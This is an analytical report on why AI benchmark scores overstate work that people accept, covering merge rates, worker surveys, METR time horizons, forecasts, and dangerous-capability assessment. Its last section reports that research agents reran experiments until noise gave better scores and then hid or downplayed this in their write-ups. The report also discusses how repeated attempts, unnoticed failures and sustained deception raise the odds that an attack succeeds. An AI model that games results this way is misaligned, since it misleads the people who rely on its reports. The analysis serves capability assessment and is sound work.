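The predictions come from a simple production model in which each stage combines work from the previous stage with human effort. If u is the amount of work arriving at a stage, relative to the amount before the tool, and human effort stays fixed, then with the values Demirer and colleagues estimated the stage's relative output is

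output = (0.75u⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied the lines of code by 3.28, for which the formula gives 1.54, or 54% more files. Repeating the calculation gives the later rows. However large u becomes, output at the next stage can't rise by more than about 59%, because people still have to do some of the work. This applies Kremer's argument about linked tasks to the steps of one production process. Agents increase output at the middle stages by more than the formula predicts, presumably because they also do some of the later work, such as opening pull requests.

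Releases could lag because reviewers turn down AI code, but also because reviewers are busy or developers have no use for more frequent releases, so the figures don't measure rejection rates. Some of the extra activity may have happened anyway, since developers tend to adopt tools when they are about to be busy. Adopting Docker, which doesn't use AI, was associated with a lasting 23% rise in commits.

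Demirer and colleagues also examined whether people used the new apps. The number of new apps rose in several of the four app marketplaces they studied, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. A growing share of apps failed to find even a modest audience. Those apps may be poor, or people may be slow to discover new ones. Either way, developers accepted the code for apps that few customers have used so far.

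### Would a manager accept it?

There is no public record of accepted work outside software, so researchers have asked workers to rate AI output. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 of these ratings, covering 6,648 kinds of task from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The research group, MIT FutureTech, used GPT-5 to write short, realistic examples of each task. Forty-one language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in at most 700 words.

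The raters were US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation. They threw out examples that seemed unrealistic, then rated five answers to each remaining one without being told that AI had written them. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 based on how a hypothetical manager would see it. A 7 meant minimally sufficient, or usable without edits, an 8 meant as good as an average worker's output, and a 9 meant better. Overall, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

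Success fell only slowly as tasks got longer. The fitted curve for a score of at least 7 is

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes a person would need)

which, with the matching curves for higher scores, gives these rates:

| Time a person would need | At least minimally sufficient | At least average | Better than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 60% | 34% |
| 1 hour | 63% | 53% | 29% |
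| 8 hours | 57% | 47% | 25% |
| 40 hours | 53% | 42% | 23% |

These rates pool all 41 models, many of them weak or old. On 90-minute tasks, the rate for the best models of each period rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Rates also varied by field, from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for the written side of installation and repair.

The study's design probably explains much of its surprising finding that models do more than half of week-long tasks acceptably. If a 40-hour job ends in a page or two of text, most of the time presumably goes on gathering information and talking to people. Here the prompt supplied the information. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that they had to leave out work that involves editing files, using software or repeated contact with others. Agents failed at these parts of a job in many of the tests above.

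The raters were also predicting how an imaginary manager would judge the answers. Nobody used the answers, and a rater could easily miss a wrong figure in a fluent reply. The study has no human baseline either. Careless rating would make the curve flatter as well as noisier, though the researchers tried to keep out careless participants by replacing about 43% of the data they first collected.

### What workers do with AI output

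For *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026 about work they had done across ten common tasks, such as analysing data, keeping records and designing software. Workers used 66% of AI output unchanged or with minor edits. They revised 27% more extensively and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5%.

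Only 6% went unchanged, however, so most of the 66% had minor edits. Raters in the MIT study, by contrast, thought a manager would take 60% of answers with no edits. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because people may edit output that was already acceptable, for example by changing a greeting or adding a client's name. But a minor edit can also correct one wrong number that would have made the client reject the work, and the survey can't separate these cases. Workers gave one answer for each kind of task they used AI for, so the percentages describe their usual experience, not a count of individual documents.

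AI usually did only part of the job. Among people who design software, 10% said AI did all or nearly all of that task, and the share was below 7% for every other task. Workers reported saving time on 53% of tasks where AI did most or all of the work and on 37% of tasks where it helped with part. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Epoch AI found no consistent relationship between how much workers edited the output and whether they saved time, which suggests the amount of editing is a poor measure of the output's value to them.

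Still, one worker in five said AI now does something that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. These workers could have kept giving the task to a person, so their switch to AI is better evidence of acceptance than a rating. It doesn't show that the work was equally good, since they may accept worse work from AI because it is cheaper and faster.

### Objections to AI itself

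Clients also judge how the work was made. Across 13 studies in *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026), 4,956 participants consistently gave less pay to workers who had used AI, however good they thought the output was. The effect also appeared when real gig workers were paid real money. A client with this attitude might reject a deliverable, or demand a discount, after learning that an agent made it.

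Most freelance clients seem relaxed about AI use. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 41 freelancers, then surveyed 200 more and 145 clients. About 79% of the freelancers used AI. About 81% of the clients encouraged it to some degree, while 14% discouraged it entirely.

Clients and freelancers disagreed more about disclosure. About 26% of clients expected freelancers to volunteer that they had used AI, but only 9% of freelancers said they would. The most common practice among the freelancers interviewed was to mention it only if the client asked. Nearly two-thirds of freelancers assumed that clients could usually recognize AI use, but clients rated their ability to do so at only 3.1 out of 5. So some clients are accepting AI work without knowing it, and their acceptance shows only that the work met their standard when they believed a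 person had done it.

Permission to use AI can also depend on details that neither side has spelled out. Freelancers considered drafting an email a minor use of AI, but clients considered it a major one if the email was for a customer. Freelancers thought a client who objected could end the contract or ask for a refund, and most said they would accept that. None described an actual dispute, so their accounts don't show how much good work clients reject for this reason.

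Disclosing AI use can change the work itself as well as how people judge it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. The workers could earn a longer contract, depending on an evaluator's feedback. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed its recommendations less often and performed worse.

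In the GitHub data on infrastructure projects, pull requests that openly came from an agent were 8.4 percentage points less likely to be merged than human ones of the same type in the same project. The gap was smaller when developers submitted an agent's code under their own names. Those developers have usually looked at the code and are vouching for it, and this extra check could explain the difference without any prejudice on the maintainers' part.

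People who design evaluations have to decide whether a dislike of AI should affect the result. The Remote Labor Index lets evaluators see which deliverable is the AI's, while the MIT study kept this from its raters. Hiding the source gives a fairer test of quality, but a prediction of what clients will buy has to account for their dislike of AI.

### Why real use looks better than a one-attempt test

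The higher figures are due in large part to the people using the agents. Better agents can't be the reason, because the agents behind the 71.5% merge rate date mostly from 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored only 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index as late as November 2026.

Suppose a bookkeeper has 100 jobs. An agent has a 90% chance of success on 30 of them and a 20% chance on the other 70, so it would score 41% on a test that allowed one attempt at each job. The bookkeeper knows roughly which jobs the agent can do, gives it the 30 easy ones and ten of the others, and does the rest by hand. The agent gets 29 of those 40 right, or about 73%. The bookkeeper then repairs six of the 11 failures, redoes three from scratch and overlooks two, which the clients send back. The clients receive 37 deliverables containing the agent's work and accept 35, or 95%.

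All three percentages describe the same agent. The 41% is closest to a benchmark score, and the 95% is closest to a merge rate or a client satisfaction rate. The three jobs that the bookkeeper redid don't appear in the clients' records, just as GitHub has no record of code that a developer deleted before opening a pull request.

There is evidence that people help AI both by choosing where to use it and by repairing its output. In the Epoch AI survey, AI use was most common in software design, but only 57% of the people who do that task used AI for any part of it. They presumably used it where they expected it to work. Most AI output in that survey had at least minor edits, and in UpBench, agents succeeded on about a fifth of the failed jobs they retried after a single round of expert comments. METR's maintainers, by contrast, judged first drafts.

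Lower stakes probably also help documentation changes get merged, since a slightly clumsy paragraph does little harm. But low stakes can't be the whole explanation, because projects also merged most of the agents' changes to infrastructure code, where a mistake can open a network to outsiders or run up a large bill. Some of those projects may be hobbies or exercises where nothing depends on the result, but we can't tell that from the merge rate alone.

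### Errors that surface later

If the owner of the kitchenware shop had skimmed the June workbook and filed it, a survey in July would have counted it as output used unchanged. Nobody would have noticed the missing days until someone compared the total with the bank deposits. Every measure of acceptance has this problem with undetected errors, for human work as well as AI work, so the useful question is whether accepted AI work turns out to be wrong more often than accepted human work.

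The few findings so far are mixed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes, which found that a merge was weak evidence of the quality of the resulting code. *Who Finishes the Job?* describes research in which developers later changed agents' code less often than human code, but their changes to agents' code were more often corrections. Fewer changes might mean that the code is good, or that nobody is using it.

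The most reassuring result comes from Barrak and colleagues, who matched 2,645 pairs of agent and human pull requests from the same projects and searched them for six known flaws in how the code manages cloud resources, such as oversized machines or logs kept for too long. Agents introduced at least one flaw in 10.4% of their pull requests, and people in 10.3%. The true odds for agents could plausibly be anywhere from 17% lower to 25% higher than for people. However, the search covered only waste and poor organisation, so it would not have found a wrong permission or a setting that fails under heavy load.

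AI is also doing more of the checking. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), only 1% of the developers surveyed had never used AI in code review. Between 39% and 46% used it to draft review comments that a person then checked, and 13% to 23% let it comment on its own. An AI reviewer may catch faults that a tired person would miss. But if AI code reviewers are as lenient as the Center for AI Safety's LLM judge was with freelance work, merge rates could rise without the code improving.

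## What the gap means for forecasts of automation

Merge rates and surveys describe what agents have already done, but forecasters need a measure that changes regularly enough to extrapolate. They most often use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR has scored most of its tasks automatically, so the difference between passing a test and satisfying a client also affects forecasts based on time horizons.

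### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives people and models the same tasks and records how long the people take. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the version of this test used until mid-2026, which had 228 tasks related to software engineering. Typically about four people attempted each task, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

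METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If t is the time a person needs, the curve is

log-odds of success = β × log₂(H / t)

Here H is the time horizon, and β is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length t doubles. When t equals H, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%. For example, a model with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6 would succeed on 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be only 24 minutes.

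A model's 50% chance of success at a given task length is usually an average over tasks that it completes at very different rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

When Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, around 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Progress has since been faster, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites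 a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is now about a work week and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

The update also includes tasks that require judgement, and models did much worse on these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and found none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

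### How reliable are the horizons?

The longest time horizons are the least certain because few tasks are hard enough to test the best models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (2026) points out that Opus 4.6 succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 shortest tasks, so those tasks give almost no information about the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. The 95% confidence interval for its 12-hour horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The November update added longer tasks, but METR estimated how long people would take to complete them.

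The human times are also disputed. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR recruited only a few people, mainly through its own professional network, and paid them by the hour. Bonuses rewarded speed, but only the fastest person on a task got the largest one. When METR tested issues from its own codebase, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the outsiders. METR answers that its horizons describe what someone new to a project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire, could do. An eight-hour horizon therefore represents much less than a day's work by an experienced employee.

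Witkin argues that these errors grow with task length, because expertise probably saves a larger share of the time on long tasks than on short ones. That would change how fast the horizons double, whereas multiplying every human time by the same number would change only the horizons themselves. Suppose an expert's time in minutes is the measured time raised to the power 0.8. A one-minute task would still take an expert a minute, but a ten-hour task would take only 2.8 hours. Horizons measured in expert time would then double every five months instead of every four.

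*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizon estimates could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is good evidence that the trend is more reliable than the horizon estimates. But the reanalysis couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

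### Fifty minutes or eight?

None of these corrections changes what counts as success. To see how much that definition matters, METR applied the time-horizon method to its maintainer study. SWE-bench gives a range for how long each issue would take a person, so METR used the range's geometric mean, which is 30 minutes for an issue in the 15-minute to one-hour group. It then fitted one curve to the test results and another to the maintainers' decisions.

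| Model | Horizon under tests | Horizon under maintainers | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 |

METR describes the result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as roughly a sevenfold overstatement, slightly more than the rounded times in the table imply.

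A gap of 24 percentage points in acceptance becomes a factor of seven in task length because success falls slowly with length on these issues. A modest drop in the whole curve therefore moves its 50% point a long way. A fall from 58% to 34% lowers the log-odds by about 1. If β, the drop in log-odds for each doubling of task length, is 0.35, that fall shortens the horizon by 2.9 doublings, or about sevenfold. If β is 0.7, the same fall shortens it only 2.7-fold.

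The factor of seven may not apply to longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's main set of tasks, human time hardly predicts difficulty for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If SWE-bench issues behave similarly, much of the drop from 50 minutes to 8 falls in a range where task length hardly predicts difficulty. The horizon estimates also depend on extrapolation, because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths.

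### What a sevenfold overstatement would do to a forecast

Suppose, all the same, that tests overstate every horizon by a constant factor k, and that horizons double every d months. Work that clients accept then reaches any given length later than work that passes tests, by

delay = d × log₂ k

A factor of seven is 2.8 doublings, so the delay is about 11 months if horizons double every four months and about 20 months if they double every seven months. The delay is the same for day-long and year-long tasks, and it shrinks as progress speeds up.

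The delay changes if the gap widens or closes. This example assumes a horizon of 40 hours under tests, doubling every four months, and an accepted horizon that is now a seventh of that, or just under six hours. The table uses a work month of 167 hours and a work year of 2,000 hours, as defined in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of coding agents and the software market.

| Standard | Months until a month-long task | Months until a year-long task |
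|---|---|---|
| Tests, doubling every 4 months | 8 | 23 |
| Acceptance, doubling every 4 months (constant gap) | 19 | 34 |
| Acceptance, doubling every 5 months (widening gap) | 24 | 42 |
| Acceptance, doubling every 3.5 months (closing gap) | 17 | 30 |

One extra month of doubling time adds eight months to the wait for year-long tasks. Forecasters therefore need a precise growth rate for accepted work, which METR's data can't provide. In METR's estimate, the doubling time for horizons was 9.8 months shorter under tests than under maintainers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 158 months shorter to 2 months longer. Across that range, the work that maintainers accept could be hardly getting longer, or it could be lengthening fast enough to catch up with the work that passes tests.

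The individual ratios are also inconclusive. They seem to rise over time mainly because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest model, has the smallest ratio and GPT-5 has the largest. Across the other three models, released between February and September 2025, the ratio rises from 5 to 9 and then falls to 6.

The gap could plausibly widen or narrow. It could widen as agents take on longer jobs, which probably contain more requirements that tests miss. If there is one such requirement per hour of work and an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each, it meets all of them on 95% of one-hour jobs but only 13% of 40-hour jobs. To meet all of them on half of the 40-hour jobs, it would need about a 98.3% chance of meeting each. The gap could narrow because many of the faults that METR's reviewers found were easy to fix, and developers can train models against rubrics that cover readability and documentation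 as well as tests.

### Work where length doesn't predict difficulty

The time-horizon method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety checked this on the Remote Labor Index in mid-2026 and found instead that success rates were flat or rose slightly as human completion time increased. Agents still couldn't do some work that a skilled professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. They took only a few minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

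A horizon has no useful meaning when a model's success rate doesn't change with project length. If a model succeeds on 16% of projects whatever their length, there is no length at which it succeeds on half. Even when success falls slightly with length, the results are strange. At the slope that Mertens and colleagues found in their worker ratings, the drop in log-odds that shortens a coding horizon sevenfold would shorten a horizon based on those ratings about 5,000-fold.

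The finding is uncertain because even the best model in the analysis completed only 38 projects, so few that a moderate downward slope could be hard to detect. Claude Fable 5.2's roughly 99 successes would allow a better test. The Center for AI Safety itself says the pattern may change as models improve.

In earlier research, METR found similar exponential trends in several fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR also found human time to be a poor predictor for tasks that involve understanding video. A forecast that agents will do month-long software tasks by a certain date therefore gives little guidance about month-long animation projects. For those, it would make more sense to track acceptance by type of work and identify which tools and skills still cause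 failures.

### Two ways to misread a score

One mistake is to read a score of 65% on a rubric as 65% of the way to automation, because the remaining criteria may be the hardest. The top average on Epoch AI's own tasks rose from 65% in October 2026 to about 82% in November, but Hong still found no task on which a model met the employee standard. A forecaster who extrapolated from the scores would have expected some automation by then.

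A low acceptance rate doesn't mean that change will be slow, because acceptance can rise suddenly after a long time near zero. On the Remote Labor Index, the best rate went from 2.5% to 15.8% and then to 41.3% in just over a year. The second increase was larger in percentage points, but the first was larger in log-odds (2.0 against 1.3), the scale that METR's curves use. On that scale, more of the measured progress happened while agents still failed at more than four-fifths of the projects. Someone who saw only the 2.5% rate in October 2025 could easily have predicted that agents would need many years before they could do much of freelancers' work.

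A forecaster can avoid both mistakes by tracking the graded score and the acceptance rate for the same tasks. If scores rise while acceptance stays at zero, the reasons for rejection become the most useful data. Acceptance might rise soon if many deliverables now have only one small fault, but it might stay at zero if they all fail the same difficult requirement.

### Should forecasters trust the trend?

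Some people discount benchmark trends heavily. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated METR horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared them with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times the horizon on Google's. For the best models in September 2026, the estimated 80% horizon was 26.7 hours, 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's work.

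A constant 133-fold overstatement would push a forecast date back by about 28 months at a four-month doubling time. Naam makes the more serious claim that the gap is growing, on the evidence that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

The 80% threshold makes a large difference, however. Real work includes some tasks that nobody could complete as described. If 15% of tasks are impossible in this way, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon can be very short even if it completes most of the tasks that are possible. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is well ahead of the other two companies. Progress looks faster at a lower success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the source of the company's data, estimates that agents completed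 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March.

Others expect clients' acceptance of agents' work to rise soon after benchmark scores do. They can point to how often forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 prediction that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. By March, Cotra, who now works at METR, thought this was much too conservative. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a work week is around the top of that range, although METR has changed its tasks since the prediction.

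That record is better evidence for the trend in test scores than for a short lag between passing tests and producing work clients accept. The best evidence for a short lag is the rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work. The best evidence against it is Epoch AI's result, along with METR's finding that models were still poor at designing evaluations. The disagreement is partly about which kind of work matters. Clients should start accepting agents' work soon after agents pass the tests in areas where faults are easy to detect and developers can train against them. It could take much longer where even experts have trouble explaining what they want.

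A third group stresses obstacles to adoption. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), the best-known statement of this view, argues that AI will change the economy over decades because organisations adapt slowly to new technology. Brand and Burnham make a narrower point about benchmarks of paid work. They expect that even if AI scored very highly, people would delegate tasks to it and check the results, and whole occupations would not be automated. *The Customer Is the Builder* extends METR's trend to tasks that take a work year, but warns that this extrapolation can't establish when customers will stop buying software and build their own.

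Adoption costs can be added to the earlier rule for when an agent is worth trying. Suppose a firm has to spend F on connecting the agent to its files, rewriting procedures and training reviewers, and spreads this cost over N jobs. The acceptance rate it needs becomes

q > (a + r + F/N)/h

With the earlier costs of $120 for an attempt and its review and $600 for a person, the required rate was 20%. A $30,000 set-up cost raises it to 25% for a firm with 1,000 jobs and to 45% for one with 200. The same agent could therefore be worthwhile for a large firm a year or more before it is for a small one. Adoption costs are a reason to expect a delay, but not necessarily a long one, because they fall as suppliers build the connections into their products.

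### What current forecasts rest on

Published forecasts differ by decades, and they also rest on very different measures.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Its median estimate was three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the kind of training behind much of the recent progress, made up a sizeable share of developers' spending on computing.

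Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws on METR's investigation of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Cotra interprets the findings to mean that overall progress there is already at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR's investigation avoids the problem of benchmark grading because it measures AI's effect on a company's real work. But it covers only one company, and METR published its report with heavy redactions.

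The longest timelines come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding prediction records) estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

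| Forecast | Prediction | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January 2026 | Longest horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | METR's horizons |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | AGI in about three years | METR's horizons |
| Ho of Epoch AI, February 2026 | Even odds of automating three of Ho's own tasks between late 2027 and early 2029 | Whether Ho would use the result |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than top professionals in all non-physical occupations by 2047 or 2050 | Judgement of experts and superforecasters |
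| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, if acceleration compounds | Speed of research at Anthropic |

The difference between tests and acceptance explains very little of this spread. If horizons double every four months and tests overstate them by a constant factor of seven, correcting for this would move a forecast of AGI from 2029 to 2030. To move it to 2050, tests would have to overstate horizons by a factor of about nine billion billion. People who expect 2050 must therefore have other reasons. They may expect progress to slow sharply, or doubt that horizons apply to most occupations. The milestone is also much more demanding, since a single occupation in which the best people still beat AI would delay it. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before the large gains on the Remote Labor Index.

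The gap matters much more for shorter forecasts. A firm deciding whether to train staff for work that agents might take over in 2027 or 2028 would care a great deal about a delay of 11 or 20 months. Of the forecasts in the table, only Ho's is based directly on whether somebody would accept the work, and it covers only three tasks, judged by one person.

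## What the gap means for judging dangerous autonomous capability

Developers and outside assessors also use benchmarks to judge whether a model could do something dangerous without human help, such as breaking into computer systems, running a long fraud or automating AI research. If benchmark scores overstate how much work clients would accept, they might overstate these abilities too. That depends on who or what decides whether a dangerous task has succeeded.

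### When the environment decides

Success is environment-judged when the result alone determines it. An attack on a computer system either gains access or fails, and untidy, undocumented code works as well as elegant code. Many of the faults that led METR's maintainers and the Remote Labor Index's evaluators to reject work would not matter to an attacker. A test that checks whether the attack worked therefore uses nearly the same standard for success as a real attack.

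Epoch AI ran a test of this kind on GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. The model compromised six recent versions of the Firefox browser in an offline test environment, without human input and for about $1,000 each (summarised by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart in *The Epoch Brief*, November 2026). A month earlier, open-weight models had struggled with even the well-defined tasks in Epoch's test of its own office work.

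Even when a benchmark judges success by the same standard as real use, its tasks may differ from real ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build working attacks on known weaknesses. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Because those weaknesses might have appeared in the models' training data, OpenAI built a second version from weaknesses of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%. The newer set may be harder, but Astra's perfect score on the old one was still a poor guide to its success on new weaknesses.

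Real targets may also have defenders watching for intruders, which test environments often lack. The best evidence of Astra's ability probably comes from human experts, who tested it without its usual safeguards and found that it could exploit previously unknown weaknesses in well-protected browsers and operating systems.

### Fifty attempts and one success

The owner of the kitchenware shop sees one workbook. An attacker can run an agent many times and ignore the failures, provided that a success is easy to recognise. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

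P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An agent that succeeds 5% of the time looks useless on a benchmark that allows one attempt, but over 50 attempts it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A client could also ask for 50 versions, but somebody would have to review them. In the earlier example, an attempt cost $50 and its review $70. At a 5% acceptance rate, each accepted deliverable would cost $2,400, four times the price of hiring a person. If a computer could check each attempt for free, each success would cost $1,000.

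Attempts are rarely independent, however. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out what a program does without seeing its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt at every task had had an independent 55.9% chance of success, it would have solved about 96% within four. There must have been some tasks that it could rarely or never solve. Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%, so it had few such tasks.

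An average success rate of 5% could mean that an agent has a 5% chance against every target, or that it always succeeds against one target in twenty and never against the rest. With fifty attempts at each target, the agent would defeat about 92% of them in the first case and still only 5% in the second. Assessors can distinguish the two cases only by running many attempts at each target and reporting the results for each one separately.

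Failed attempts can also alert a defender. If each failure has a chance d of ending the whole campaign, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

For p = 5%, this is 84% if d is 1%, 51% if d is 5%, and 21% if d is 20%. The 92% figure is most realistic when the attacker can practise unseen, and much too high when every attempt touches a monitored system.

### When people have to stay convinced

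In other dangerous tasks, people judge the agent's work. An agent that impersonates a colleague for months, or holds a job under a false identity, has to satisfy people who can become suspicious at any time. Something like the client's standard applies here too, because one wrong detail can undo much good work. An agent with a 99% chance of getting through each day without raising suspicion has only a 37% chance of lasting 100 days. It would need about 99.3% a day to have an even chance of lasting that long.

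A victim is often less careful than a client, though, because the victim has no brief to compare the messages with and may not know there is anything to check. But assessors who measure deception with simulated people could overestimate an agent's ability to deceive, since Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers were more cooperative than real ones.

Repeated attempts matter here too if the fraudster doesn't care who falls for the fraud. Approaching 1,000 strangers gives the fraudster 1,000 attempts, and each payment shows that one worked. People's judgement is much better protection when the plan depends on deceiving one particular person for a long time.

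Many real operations would require both kinds of success. Getting into a company's network is environment-judged, but staying there for months depends partly on whether its staff notice. So an agent's score on the break-in alone is an upper limit on the chance that the whole operation works.

### AI research lies in between

Safety assessors worry about AI doing AI research because AI that improves AI could speed up progress until people can no longer oversee it. A better training method produces a better model whatever anyone thinks of the write-up, but properly testing an idea can take an expensive training run. Researchers therefore have to judge which ideas justify a run, and afterwards whether the improvement was real.

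Agents do best where a measurement can replace that judgement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 train other models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, and measured the results with public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and starting the agents from human ideas didn't improve their results. The best methods also worked on larger models and on a benchmark that the agents hadn't trained against, which makes it less likely that the agents had merely exploited quirks of the tests.

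METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes another environment-judged experiment, a pilot measuring how much agents help people. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

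This figure compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. METR had tried to measure that directly, but reported in February that its study design was breaking down (METR, 2026). The study was probably missing the most active AI users, mainly because developers now expected so much from AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse, and some developers said they chose different tasks when they had agents. Giving everybody AI and the same task avoids most of these problems, but it limits the result to one task with a single number to improve, the kind of work that suits agents best.

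**InnovationEval.** Epoch AI tested agents on a whole research project instead. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and no internet access. The agents had to invent a method of improving a model after its main training. Owen and Bye compared the results with those of a recent paper by human researchers, which neither agent had seen. That paper was about Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

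Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training considerably. After Owen and Bye corrected for that and excluded improvements that violated the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%, and Sol seemed to have achieved even that by copying older methods. Fable 5's method gave no improvement.

Both agents claimed more than they had achieved. When progress stalled, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

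Repeated attempts helped the imaginary attacker because a successful break-in is easy to recognize. In research, repeated attempts can produce false successes. If a useless method's scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true average. Or suppose that one idea in 100 works, and that a test detects it but also passes 5% of the useless ones. Testing 100 ideas would then produce about one real discovery and five false ones, and a person would have to check all six.

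Later models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they didn't match its results either. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the paper's method without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Even Fable 5, when given the paper's text, fell short. The agents therefore had trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

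One comparison isn't enough to rank agents against researchers. The SDPO method worked well enough to publish, and most researchers' ideas presumably don't. No human team worked on the same problem with the same computing budget, so we don't know how many competent researchers would also have ended up with 15% or nothing.

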